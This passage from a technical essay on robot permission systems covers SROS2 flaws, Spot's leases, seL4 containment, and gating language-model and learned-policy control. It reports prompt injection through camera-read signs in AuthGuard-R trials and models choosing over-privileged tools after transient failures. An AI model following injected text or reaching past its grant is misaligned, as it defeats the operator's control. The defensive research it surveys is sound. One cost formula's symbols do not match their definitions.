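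The rule therefore lets the program drive anywhere at any speed the base accepts. An owner could restrict the program further with additional channels. For example, the delivery program could publish on a topic called `/slow_velocity`, and a trusted node could cap every speed at 0.8 m/s before passing it on to `/cmd_vel`. If only the trusted node's enclave may publish on `/cmd_vel`, the program has no permitted way to go faster. The trusted node could also read the robot's position and stop it at the edge of the corridor.

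This turns a channel into something like a capability with fixed terms, but it doesn't scale well. Giving each errand its own channel would require the owner's software to create a topic, start a trusted node and sign new permission files several times an hour. SROS2 suits rules that rarely change, such as "the camera software never drives". The terms of a single errand belong in a request that a gateway can read.

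ROS 2 actions suit this better. An *action* is a longer task that one program asks another to carry out, such as driving to a position. The client sends a goal, and code in the action server accepts or rejects it. If the server accepts, it can report progress while the robot moves and send a result at the end, and the client can ask it to cancel. A developer can therefore add a check that rejects every goal in the server room before any motion starts.

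Treating callers differently is difficult. In the standard libraries, the code that decides whether to accept a goal receives the goal and its identifying number, but not the identity of the program that sent it. SROS2 can restrict which enclaves may send goals at all. Neither mechanism alone can accept the server room as a goal from the courier program but reject it from the cup program, so the navigation server can still become a confused deputy. A developer could fix this by adding a capability field to the goal message and checking it in the acceptance code. The standard reply to a goal also doesn't include a reason for rejection, so the server would need another channel to explain a refusal.

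An action server protects the robot only if the client can't bypass it. If the delivery program can publish on `/cmd_vel` as well as send navigation goals, it can still drive the wheels itself after the server rejects a goal. The robot therefore needs both an SROS2 policy that reserves `/cmd_vel` for the navigation software and a check on each goal before that software accepts it.

### Flaws in SROS2

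Even a correct policy depends on the software that enforces it. *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2022) examines that software with a model checker, which searches a simplified model of a system for states that break a stated rule. Because ROS 2 has more than 500,000 lines of code, the paper extracts and models only the functions involved in communication between nodes.

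The researchers found four vulnerabilities in several versions of ROS 2. Their attacker controls one robot in a group and has its valid credentials, but can't forge certificates or break the encryption. Such an attacker could send messages to nodes, or receive messages from topics, that the policy didn't allow it to access. The researchers confirmed the flaws in simulation and on physical robots, using software from Amazon and from Open Robotics, which maintains ROS 2. A single malicious robot could halt the system or cause other robots to crash.

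Open Robotics acknowledged the findings and added a mitigation for certificate revocation to ROS 2, which Deng and colleagues call temporary. They think a thorough repair would require redesigning SROS2's access control, and they offer a separate encryption library as an alternative that leaves ROS 2's source code unchanged. An owner who relies on SROS2 today should therefore check which version the robot runs and whether its software consults the list of revoked certificates.

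Many owners may never set up such permissions, because security is optional in ROS 2. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a survey of the ROS community in which 73 per cent of participants thought they had invested too little in protecting their robots, and only 26 per cent said they had invested at all. They argue that people won't use security tools that are hard to use. That seems right, and it is a reason to avoid any scheme that requires owners to sign a new file for every errand.

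### The platforms compared

Of these designs, RCAN comes closest to a permission system written for robots from the start, because it assigns a required access level to each robot skill. But the levels are coarse, because the CONTROL scope doesn't separate waypoints from motor commands. Unlike the other entries in the table, RCAN is a small open protocol, partly still in draft, and whether a robot enforces it depends on who builds the robot's software.

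| Platform | What a permission covers | Whom it identifies | How to narrow or withdraw it | Other ways to the motors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot's accounts and leases | Operating the robot; control of the body, legs, arm or gripper | A user account or an approved payload | Delegate one body part; take the lease by force | Joint control, if the robot has the licence |
| Spot's joint control | All joints | The licensed robot | Commands expire; no finer division described | This is the lower route |
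| Franka's research interface | The whole arm and hand | One researcher's computer at a time | Switch the interface off | None for the apps while it is active |
| ROS 2 with SROS2 | Publishing or subscribing on named topics, and use of named services and actions | An enclave, which may contain many programs | Sign new permission files; revoke certificates | Any program with direct access to the motor hardware |
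| ROS 2 actions | One goal, such as a destination | Nobody, unless the developer adds a field | Reject or cancel the goal | The velocity topic, unless SROS2 closes it |
| RCAN | Every skill at an access level | A caller with that level | Assign a lower level | Depends on the robot |

None of these platforms comes with a permission that combines a skill, a place, an object and a caller. An owner can add one to several of them, provided programs can't bypass it.

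### Closing the other routes

A permission check is effective only if programs can't bypass it. If the delivery program runs on the same computer as the permission gateway and has administrator rights there, it can alter the gateway or write to the motor hardware directly. SROS2 wouldn't prevent this, because it controls messages, not a program's access to the hardware of its own computer.

Spot is unusually good at preventing customers' programs from bypassing its access checks. Boston Dynamics signs all the software that runs on the robot, and the robot verifies the signatures before executing anything. Customers' programs run on a separate laptop, server or payload and connect to the robot through its network interface. A firewall separates the robot from both its payloads and the outside network. A customer's program can therefore ordinarily reach the motors only through services that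 check its login and lease.

One exception is the service connection that Boston Dynamics keeps for support. The company says it uses this connection only with the customer's consent, and customers can block it. Its protections also focus on attackers with physical access for a limited time, so someone who steals a robot may find new ways in. The barrier still looks sound for the delivery program. Spot's main shortcoming is that the permissions behind the barrier are too broad.

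An owner could remedy that by adding a permission gateway as a payload. The gateway would hold the robot's only program account and the lease on its body. The cup program would send its requests and its capability to the gateway, which would check the route, fix the planner setting and pass on the permitted command under its own lease. A person with a tablet could still take control at any time.

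There is no firewall between payloads, so the gateway would need its own protection against other payloads on the same robot. It would also have to store its password where no other program could read it, and the cup program should run on a different computer, or at least in strict isolation. Spot's own software would then act as the actuator gateway, but it would enforce Boston Dynamics' limits rather than those of the errand.

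On a robot that an owner builds from parts, a separate motor computer can provide a similar barrier, but only if the main computer has no other path to the motor drives. If the main computer is also connected to the drives' bus, a program running on it can bypass the motor computer. If the motor computer obeys every command it receives, an attacker who controls the main computer still controls the robot. The motor computer therefore has to work as an actuator gateway.

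### A helicopter under attack

Separate computers add weight and cost, so designers also want to isolate programs that share one. The best-known trial of this was on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, used it as one of the test vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which investigated whether engineers could make vehicles much harder to hack.

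Engineers rebuilt the software of a helicopter's mission computer on seL4, a small kernel whose developers have proved mathematically that its code follows its specification. seL4 is a capability system, so the engineers could put the camera software in its own compartment, without any capability for the functions that keep the helicopter on course.

In February 2017, the helicopter flew a route in Arizona while testers attacked its mission computer through rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick. The attack took over some subsystems, but the helicopter completed its flight safely and the safety pilot didn't touch the controls. In earlier tests, attackers who started with full control of the camera's compartment had failed to break out of it.

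The trial is strong evidence that capabilities can contain a compromised program on a real vehicle. A walking robot could use the same method to deny its camera software or language model access to the legs. But containment protects only what is outside the compartment. The compromised program could still misuse the camera, and if an attacker had compromised the navigation software, isolation alone wouldn't have kept the helicopter on its approved route. The proof also assumes that the hardware behaves correctly. For example, a device that can write directly to memory could bypass the kernel unless other hardware restricts it, as it does on Spot.

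Commercial robots can be much easier to take over. In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed flaws in the Bluetooth service that several Unitree robots, including the Go2 quadruped and the G1 humanoid, use to receive Wi-Fi settings. The flaws could give someone nearby full administrative control of the robot's onboard computer. Later that month, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would distribute them in updates.

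A service that stores a network name and a password needs permission to change only those two settings, but on these robots it ran with authority over the entire computer, so a mistake in a minor feature exposed everything that computer could do. Under a design like the helicopter's, the same mistake would have let an attacker change the Wi-Fi settings but not move the robot's legs. A permission gateway on the same computer would have offered no protection, because an attacker with administrative control could have replaced it.

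## Do permissions hold when a language model plans the robot's actions?

An attacker had to break into the robot's computer to exploit the Unitree flaws. A robot that follows a language model's plans can do the wrong thing without a break-in, because the model reads text from the robot's surroundings and may treat it as an instruction.

### How a model's text becomes a movement

A language model only produces text, so other software has to turn that text into motion. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model receives descriptions of the available tools and writes a structured call to one of them. A host program executes the call and returns the result, which can influence the model's next call.

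Many developers connect language models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and they can put an MCP server in front of ROS. The server could offer a `navigate_to` tool, which sends a destination to the navigation software as an action goal, and a general `publish` tool, which sends any message to any topic. The `publish` tool is convenient for research, but it lets the model send speeds directly to `/cmd_vel`, bypassing every check on destinations. A tool server for an office robot should therefore offer only skills that the permission gateway checks.

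SROS2 treats the server that handles the model's tool calls as one program with one set of permissions, whoever gave the model its task. If the owner and a visitor can both talk to the model, the server uses the same authority for both and can become a confused deputy, doing things for the visitor that only the owner may request. Each tool call therefore has to carry the capability for the current task. The host program should attach this capability so that the model never handles it.

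Tools also bring in untrusted text. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent needs permission to read an email inbox, which can also contain hostile instructions. The same is true of a robot's camera and microphone. Nobody can control everything a robot sees and hears, so the design lets the model propose any action but prevents anything it writes from adding to the grant.

### Models that reach for the stronger tool

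This limit is useful even when nobody attacks the robot, because models often use more authority than a task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a finding from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) that 6 of 11 models chose over-privileged tools in more than 30 per cent of cases. The second paper's results support this figure, but it doesn't describe the models' first choices.

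Yang and colleagues built 544 simulated software tasks. Each offers three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can complete the task. In one task, the model must change an employee's manager. An ordinary tool makes the change through the personnel system's normal workflow, while a powerful one writes directly to the database. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error. A model counts as over-privileged if it calls a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones, so the 30 per cent includes cases where a model switched after a failure. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 tasks, but it switched to one after a single failure in 13 tasks and after two failures in 35.

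Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the same tasks on eight models, seven of which Yang and colleagues had also tested.

| Model | Over-privileged, Yang and colleagues | Over-privileged, rerun | Powerful tool used at any point, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
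| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% |

The eighth model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored 63.4 per cent, so three of the eight exceeded 30 per cent. The large drop for Llama suggests that the exact rates depend on the set-up, and the two studies differed in tool order and in how they ran the models. But the original measure can also understate the problem, because it doesn't count a model that tries each ordinary tool once and then uses a powerful one, even though retrying any ordinary tool would have worked. Kimi K2.5 did this in most tasks.

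Neither study involved a robot, but grasping and navigation often fail for temporary reasons, such as somebody standing in the corridor. A planner that responded to a blocked path by calling `publish` would make the same mistake with a moving machine.

Telling the model about privilege helps. Parkinson and colleagues labelled each tool with its privilege level and instructed the models to use the least privilege they needed. With both measures, Qwen3.5-397B's over-privileged rate fell from 38.4 to 2.9 per cent, but it still used a powerful tool at some point in 39.3 per cent of tasks. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is less reliable. Yang and colleagues found that one such method cut the harmfulness score of Qwen2.5-7B from 41.9 to 6.7 per cent, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent.

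*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) takes a stricter approach, hiding each risky tool from the model until the task needs it and trusted software has recorded the necessary authorisation. An email agent that only has to summarise a message never receives the tool for sending one. A robot's planner might receive a "pour" tool only after the owner has confirmed that the robot may empty the cup. In tests on a controlled benchmark, this stopped injected instructions from triggering the hidden high-risk tools, but the protection failed when injected text could forge the record of authorisation. The server also has to refuse calls to hidden tools, since a model can generate a tool's name without being shown it.

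### A signed mission and a misleading sign

Two systems from 2025 restrict software agents from outside the model. CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, uses one model to plan from the user's request and another, without access to tools, to read untrusted text. An interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks it before a tool call. Progent, by Shi and colleagues, checks tool calls against a policy. According to Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, Progent can narrow the policy automatically but needs approval to widen it.

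AuthGuard-R (Chepuri and Srivastava, September 2026) applies both source tracking and an external policy to robots. In its main scenario, a hospital robot has to carry a package of medicine from a pharmacy desk to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30.

The operator first signs a mission, a structured record that lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and regions, the numerical limits and the expiry time. Software creates this record from the operator's request. A language model may propose the entries, but a conventional program checks their form, and the operator confirms them before signing. If the request mentions only "the office", the software has to prompt the operator to specify which one. The signature covers the whole record, including the robot's identity, so nobody can use a mission for a small delivery robot on a stronger industrial arm.

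During the mission, the model may propose actions in free text, program code or tool calls. A component called the normaliser converts each proposal into a fixed action schema, with fields for the action type, object, origin, destination, numerical parameters and tool. It rejects any proposal with a missing or ambiguous field, and it is not allowed to replace an unknown object with the nearest known one.

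Each value also carries a *source label*, which records where the value came from. The source can be an operator, a supervisor, a trusted sensor, the camera, the microphone, a retrieved document, the robot's memory or the model itself. A rule for each field lists the sources that may set it. For example, a trusted sensor can update the robot's position, but only an authenticated operator or supervisor can set the destination. The prompt can therefore contain both the mission and the text of a sign without giving the sign the operator's authority.

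The authorisation gate then checks the signature, the expiry time, the robot's identity, whether the mission is still active, and every protected field with its source. If $C_1$ to $C_m$ are the individual checks, the gate accepts action $a$ under mission $M$, in state $s$ at time $t$, only if all of them succeed:

$$\text{Auth}(M,a,s,t) = C_1(M,a,s,t) \wedge \dots \wedge C_m(M,a,s,t)$$

A riskier action, such as entering a restricted area, may also need a supervisor's approval. An independent safety gate checks the physical motion, and the controller moves the robot only if both gates accept.

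Suppose the robot's camera captures a printed notice saying that Station 101 has closed and packages should go to Station 103. The model proposes a new trip at 14:20.

| Field | Signed mission | Model's proposal | Source of the proposed value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Package P1 | Package P1 | Operator | Accepted |
| Route | Public corridor | Public corridor | Operator | Accepted |
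| Time | Before 14:30 | 14:20 | Trusted clock | Accepted |
| Destination | Station 101 | Station 103 | Camera | Rejected |

The gate rejects the destination because Station 103 is not in the signed mission and because the camera has no right to set a destination. Even if the model's output attributed the change to the operator, the gate would still compare the proposal with the signed mission, which specifies a different station.

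The notice may be genuine, so the robot can stop and ask the operator, who can sign a new version of the mission that names Station 103. A false notice can therefore delay the medicine, but it can't by itself send the medicine to the wrong station.

### 240 trials with two planners

Chepuri and Srivastava first tested the gates without a language model. They wrote eleven actions that were physically safe but outside the mission, and seven legitimate ones. The safety gate alone allowed all eleven unauthorised actions. The two gates together blocked all eleven and allowed all seven legitimate ones.

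They then tested two language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, as planners in 240 trials. In each trial, an attack used untrusted content to try to change the mission. Half used fixed attacks, and the other half used attacks that adapted to the planner's answers.

| Planner | Attack | Planner followed the deviation | Gate rejected the resulting action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 of 11 |
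| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Adaptive | 12 of 60 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Adaptive | 36 of 60 | 36 of 36 |
| Total | | 109 of 240 | 109 of 109 |

As a planner, Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted most attacks, but it accepted a substituted object all ten times in the fixed trials. An owner who relied on the model's own judgement would have had some protection with Claude Haiku 4.5 and very little with the other planner, and could not have predicted which attacks would succeed.

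The gate's perfect score is less surprising because the researchers counted a planner as misled when its action changed a protected field of the mission, and the gate rejects actions whose protected fields don't match the mission. As with the rule-based check in *AEROS*, the score shows that the code applies its rules, but not that those rules match what the operator intended.

In one early trial, the gate accepted an unwanted return to base because the mission permitted the robot to return but omitted the intended condition that its battery be low. The gate rejected the replayed action only after someone noticed the omission and the researchers added the condition.

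Chepuri and Srivastava call their results preliminary. They have not yet run AuthGuard-R in a full simulator or in a ROS 2 system that carries out the actions, so the trials don't show how a planner and a moving robot would behave after a refusal. In ROS 2, they would put the gate between the planner and the action server. Every command has to pass through the gate to reach the motors, so that a crash of the gate doesn't open a direct path to the robot. The robot would also need something like the excavator study's one-time leases to tie each approval to a particular motion.

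The evidence on wrongly refused actions is limited. Even a gate that refused one legitimate action in three would have about a 6 per cent chance of accepting all seven. The seven actions were also written for the test, whereas people in a hospital make requests that are vague, unusual or incomplete.

The researchers give the cost of the checks as formulas, without measured times. If the gate verifies the signature once and then checks $n$ actions, the average time per action is

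$$\frac{v + h}{n} + c + w$$

where $C_{\text{sig}}$ is the time to verify the signature, $C_H$ the time to compute the mission's digital fingerprint, $C_j$ the time for check $j$ and $C_{\text{log}}$ the time to write the log. Most of these checks compare a value with a list or a limit, so they should take little time compared with the model's planning. A check on geometry may take longer, and a supervisor's approval could take minutes.

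### A wrong mission or a wrong object

The gate enforces the mission that the operator signed, which may not be the one the operator wanted. Suppose a nurse says "Station 115" and the speech software records "Station 150". If the nurse confirms the record without noticing the error, the robot goes to Station 150 with a valid signature. AuthGuard-R treats speech near the robot as untrusted by default, so speech alone can't authorise a trip, but confirmation catches such errors only if the nurse reads the record. People who confirm dozens of missions a day may stop reading them, as users of coding agents do with permission prompts.

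The confirmation screen should show the few terms that matter, such as the package, the destination and any permission to record. Trusted software should generate this text from the structured mission. If the language model wrote the summary, a misled model could write Station 101 when the mission listed Station 103. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa recommend something similar for requests to widen a software agent's authority.

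Errors of perception are harder to catch. The mission names package P1, but only the robot's sensors can establish which box on the desk is P1. If the robot identifies boxes by their printed labels, somebody who swaps two labels can make it deliver the wrong medicine, even though every field in the proposed action matches the mission. Rooms pose the same problem. A sign can't replace "Station 101" with "Station 103", but if the robot navigates by reading door plates, somebody who swaps the plates changes which room it takes to be "Station 101".

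Source labels don't solve this, because they record where a value came from, not whether it is true. Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge that if the robot's position software reports Room 101 while the robot is in Room 103, the gate may approve an action in the wrong place. Checking a second, independent source makes such errors less likely. The robot could compare the door plate with its position on a map, or scan a code that the pharmacy's own system issued for the package, and stop if it found a mismatch.

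### Harm within the grant

Iyer and Babu state that their method doesn't prevent misuse of a tool after valid authorisation, or a call to a permitted tool with the wrong details. A robot planner chooses many such details. If the mission specifies only "deliver to Station 101", a misled model could have the robot leave the medicine on an open counter, where any visitor could take it. The operator can prevent this by specifying the locked drawer behind the counter, but no grant will rule out every bad choice.

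A misled planner can also fail by doing nothing. The robot is normally allowed to stop, so repeated false warnings could keep it standing in the corridor while a patient waits. The gate can reject a forbidden action but can't make the planner propose a useful one. Software that doesn't depend on the model therefore needs to alert the operator when a delivery is late.

Actions that are each permitted can cause harm in combination. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose that an agent should never combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside in one session. The restriction would continue after the agent gave up permission to read the data, because the agent might still have the data in memory. This rule could have stopped the Labrador app from reading the credit card number into the telephone, if it counted the robot's speaker as an outside channel.

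But a hospital robot sees posters and patients' names on almost every trip, so under this rule it could hardly ever speak or use the network without an exception from its owner. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa recognise that the restriction would hamper legitimate work, and they haven't tested the proposal.

### A new grant for every task

Someone still has to write a narrow grant for each task, and an operator with twenty errands a day won't write them all by hand. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested whether a small language model could write these grants for office software. Noyan trained the model on 500 task descriptions from an invented company and tested it on another 100. Each description was labelled with the permissions the task required, out of a possible 15. A fixed ceiling for each department limited what the model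 could grant.

Noyan measured how much unnecessary access each method removed, counting the riskiest permissions three times as heavily as the least risky. Compared with granting everything, the department ceilings alone removed 27.9 per cent of the weighted total, and adding the model raised this to 84.4 per cent. But the measure also counts permissions that the model wrongly removed, and 21 of the 100 test tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should remove needed permissions in fewer than 10 per cent of tasks.

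A larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrongly withheld a permission in only 11 per cent of tasks, but it granted an unnecessary one in 42 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the small model at the same settings. If a robot with 20 errands a day wrongly withheld permissions as often as the small model did, about four errands would stop. Predicting which permissions a robot needs would probably be harder than choosing among 15 office permissions, because the robot's permissions would also involve spatial limits and forces.

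The model that writes the grant can also be misled, and Noyan warns that it will grant too much if an attacker has altered the task description. On a robot, the description should therefore come directly from the operator, before the planner has read any signs or heard any bystanders, and the owner's ceiling should apply regardless of the description.

The planner's response to a missing permission or a failed tool matters as much as the refusal. In the rerun by Parkinson and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but it completed only 19.9 per cent of tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the failures and stopped, although a second try would have worked. Instructing it to use the least privilege and to retry at the same level raised completion to 32.0 per cent. A gateway that distinguishes deferred requests from refused ones would give such a planner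 less reason to give up or look for a more powerful tool.

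## What can be permitted when a learned policy outputs joint commands directly?

The permission gateway can allow, defer or refuse a planner's call to "grasp", but some learned policies never make such a call. A *vision-language-action model* is a learned policy that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the white cup on the tray", and outputs a rapid stream of joint or hand movements. Reaching, grasping and lifting all happen within that stream, so the gateway never receives a request to grasp. The motor commands don't show what a movement is for either, which makes this a serious objection to any design that checks permissions at the level of skills.

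### Two current models

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with about five billion parameters, developed by Physical Intelligence, that can fold laundry and operate an espresso machine. Each time it runs, the model outputs a *chunk* of 50 future actions, which are target positions for either the joints or the hand. Most of the company's robots carry out 50 actions a second, so a chunk covers one second of motion. The robot executes the first 15 or 25 actions and then switches to a newer chunk. A simple feedback controller drives the joints towards each target.

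A policy's actual command rate can be lower than intended. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), an earlier model from the same company was meant to send a small arm 30 actions a second, but later bench tests measured 18.5 to 19.9. A gateway that stopped the arm whenever a command came more than 40 milliseconds after the last one would have interrupted normal operation.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes three neural networks that together control a humanoid robot. The slowest interprets the scene and the instruction. The next sets targets for every joint 200 times a second, and the fastest keeps the robot balanced by sending commands to the actuators 1,000 times a second. In a four-minute demonstration, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher. When its hands were full, it closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot. These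 movements were useful but would have violated a grant that lets only the gripper touch things. The account is the company's own and gives no failure rate.

The prompt for π0.7 can include a subtask in plain text, such as "open the fridge door", which a person or another learned model supplies and may change during the run. A gateway could check each new subtask much as it checks a skill call. It could not check the goals in Helix 02 this way, because the slowest network passes them to the next as *latents*, lists of numbers that only the networks trained on them can decode. π0.7 can also work from a generated picture of the desired result instead of text, so an owner who wants to check subtasks has to require text.

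### Permission to start the policy

One answer is to treat starting the policy as the skill. A program might ask to run version 12 of a policy at the kitchen counter for up to 60 seconds, with the instruction "put the white cup by the kettle on the tray". The gateway checks this request against the grant like any other request. It then passes the approved instruction directly to the policy, so the program can't get one instruction approved and use another.

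This controls who may start the policy, for which task, where, when and how often, but not what the robot does during the 60 seconds, because the instruction influences the policy without constraining it. Ai and colleagues explain that if a robot always did the same thing in a given scene during training, the resulting model often ignores the instruction and repeats that behaviour. They tested this by asking robots to put rubbish in the bin for dirty dishes and dishes in the rubbish bin, the reverse of the training data. They report that π0.7 did much better than its predecessors, but this doesn't guarantee that it will follow every instruction.

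Policies also pick up the wrong things. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight vision-language-action models in simulation. In the failures, the models often made a stable, collision-free grasp of the wrong object, especially when several objects looked alike. The paper doesn't report how often, but in an office, a robot with valid permission to start could take somebody else's cup this way.

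Some parts of a prompt look like limits but only guide the model. For example, a prompt for π0.7 can contain "Speed: 8000", which gives the length of the task in time steps, or 160 seconds at 50 steps a second. This encourages the model to work at that pace, but the arm can still move faster, so a speed limit has to come from software outside the model.

### Limits on what the policy can output

The actuator gateway can reject commands for joints that the grant doesn't cover and cap the speed of the rest. At 50 actions a second, a limit of 0.5 radians per second means that successive targets for a joint may differ by at most 0.01 radians. Suppose the policy commands a step of 0.03 radians for one joint and 0.01 for another. Clipping only the larger step would send the hand in a different direction. Dividing both steps by three would slow the hand but keep it moving in roughly the intended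 direction.

For an arm on a fixed base, the gateway can also calculate from the joint angles where the hand and elbow will be, and keep them inside a box above the counter. Limiting force is less direct, because a target position doesn't specify a force. If the policy commands the fingers to close to a width smaller than the cup, they press on it with a force that depends on the controller's settings. The gateway therefore needs to limit motor torque as well as position.

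Such limits hold whatever the policy has learned. But they are the same for a cup and a phone in the same box, and they don't change when a person reaches into it. They are also risky on a humanoid, where capping an ankle's torque could cause a fall. In a system like Helix 02, it would probably be safer to limit the joint targets before they reach the balancing network, and leave that network enough freedom to keep the robot upright.

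### A verified controller that takes over

A third answer is to put a filter between the policy and the motors that responds to what is happening around the robot. The *Simplex architecture* is an established way to do this. Engineers first proposed it for testing complex new controllers on safety-critical systems, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains. It has three parts:

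- a high-performance controller, which does the task and which nobody has verified;
- a safe controller, which is simple enough to verify and may do no more than bring the machine to a halt;
- a monitor, which decides which of the two controls the machine.

The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover. If an office robot needs 0.44 metres to stop from 0.8 m/s, the monitor must switch at least that far from a closed room. A controller's *region of attraction* is the set of states from which it reliably brings the system back to a desired state. If engineers can prove this only for a small region, the monitor has to interrupt the policy early and often. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for mobile robots that reduces this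 problem by calculating the region for the current conditions and choosing among several safe controllers. The design kept the robot safe when the researchers introduced faults, and it worked with a main controller trained by imitation.

Simplex suits learned policies because nobody has to verify the policy. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats complete verification of realistic learned systems as still infeasible. One variant, Black-Box Simplex, doesn't need access to the main controller's internals, according to *PIER* (2026). In principle, a company could retrain its policy every week without repeating the safety argument, since that argument would concern only the monitor and the safe controller. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that nobody had precisely stated the conditions under which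 this holds, and that a widely used certification method violates them. A retrained policy may respond differently to the same instruction, so a permission to start a policy lacks this advantage even in principle and should name the policy's version.

A verified safe controller is hard to find for a humanoid. Figure reports that its balancing network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. If the monitor took control away from the other two networks, the robot would still depend on this learned network to stay upright. The problem is much easier for a fixed arm, which can usually stop and hold its position.

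The same switch can enforce the end of a permission. When the owner cancels the errand, the monitor gives control to the safe controller and discards the remaining actions in the policy's current chunk. Otherwise, a robot that executes 25 actions at a time could keep acting for half a second after the permission was cancelled.

### Control barrier functions

Simplex replaces the policy's command completely, whereas a *control barrier function* lets software change it only as much as necessary. The function $h$ is positive inside the permitted region, zero at the boundary and negative outside. The software accepts a command only if

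$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. Far from the boundary $h$ is large, so it may fall quickly. At the boundary $h$ is zero, so it may not fall at all. The Robotarium's rule for keeping robots inside its arena has this form.

Suppose $h$ is a robot's distance to a boundary in metres and $\alpha$ is 1 per second. A robot 0.4 metres away may approach at no more than 0.4 m/s, and a robot 0.1 metres away at no more than 0.1 m/s. A robot that starts 0.4 metres away and always moves at the limit has $0.4e^{-t}$ metres left after $t$ seconds, which is about 15 centimetres after one second and 2 centimetres after three, so it keeps getting closer to the boundary without crossing it.

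If $u_{\text{policy}}$ is the velocity that the policy requests, the filter sends the motors the closest velocity that satisfies the condition:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

At 0.4 metres from the boundary, the filter leaves a request for 0.3 m/s towards it unchanged. If the policy requests 0.7 m/s towards the boundary and 0.2 m/s along it, the filter reduces the first speed to 0.4 m/s and leaves the second unchanged.

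The boundary can also move. If it surrounds a person walking towards the arm at 0.5 m/s, the distance shrinks at 0.5 m/s even if the arm stands still. When the distance is 0.4 metres, the condition lets it shrink at no more than 0.4 m/s, so the arm has to back away at 0.1 m/s or more. If the person approaches faster than the arm can retreat, no command satisfies the condition. The calculation also assumes that the motors follow the filtered velocity closely and that the distance is measured accurately.

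### Experiments with filters on learned policies

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a barrier function to π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7. A separate vision-language model identifies the object in the scene most likely to get in the way. Other software locates that object with depth cameras and encloses it in an ellipsoid, and $h$ is the distance between this ellipsoid and another around the robot's hand. The filter takes about 0.36 milliseconds per step, a small fraction of the time the policy needs. Hu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10, so the filter intervenes late. A hand 4 centimetres from an obstacle may still approach it at 0.4 m/s.

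They tested it in simulation on 1,600 episodes of table-top tasks with obstacles. With the hand free to move and turn in all directions, the share of episodes without a collision rose from 17.1 to 68.9 per cent. Task completion also rose, from 57.8 to 67.5 per cent, partly because the robot no longer knocked obstacles over in front of the things it had to pick up. But in the longest tasks, completion fell from 54.3 to 46.3 per cent.

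Hu and colleagues protect only the hand, and from only one obstacle. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) protect the whole arm and anything it is holding. Their software divides the space around the robot into small cells and marks the occupied ones. It then solves Poisson's equation, a standard equation in physics, to obtain a smooth function $h$ that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in free space. Wilkinson and colleagues compared the two filters on the same simulated tasks, with stricter rules for counting collisions.

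| Result in 1,600 simulated episodes | π0.5 alone | Filter by Hu and colleagues | Filter by Wilkinson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | 23.1% | 73.0% | 91.2% |
| Task completed | 49.1% | 68.1% | 55.5% |
| Task completed without a collision | 18.3% | 54.4% | 52.1% |

The last row shows practically no difference between the filters, but the newer one prevents more collisions and leaves more tasks unfinished. That makes it better for enforcing permissions, since an owner would usually rather the robot leave a cup on the counter than take it against the rules. The comparison may also overstate the older filter's performance, because Wilkinson and colleagues gave it the correct obstacle labels, and misidentified obstacles caused some of the collisions in the original study.

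Neither filter prevented every collision, despite the mathematical guarantees. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles the cameras did not detect, objects that slipped in the gripper, and errors in how the simulator handles contact.

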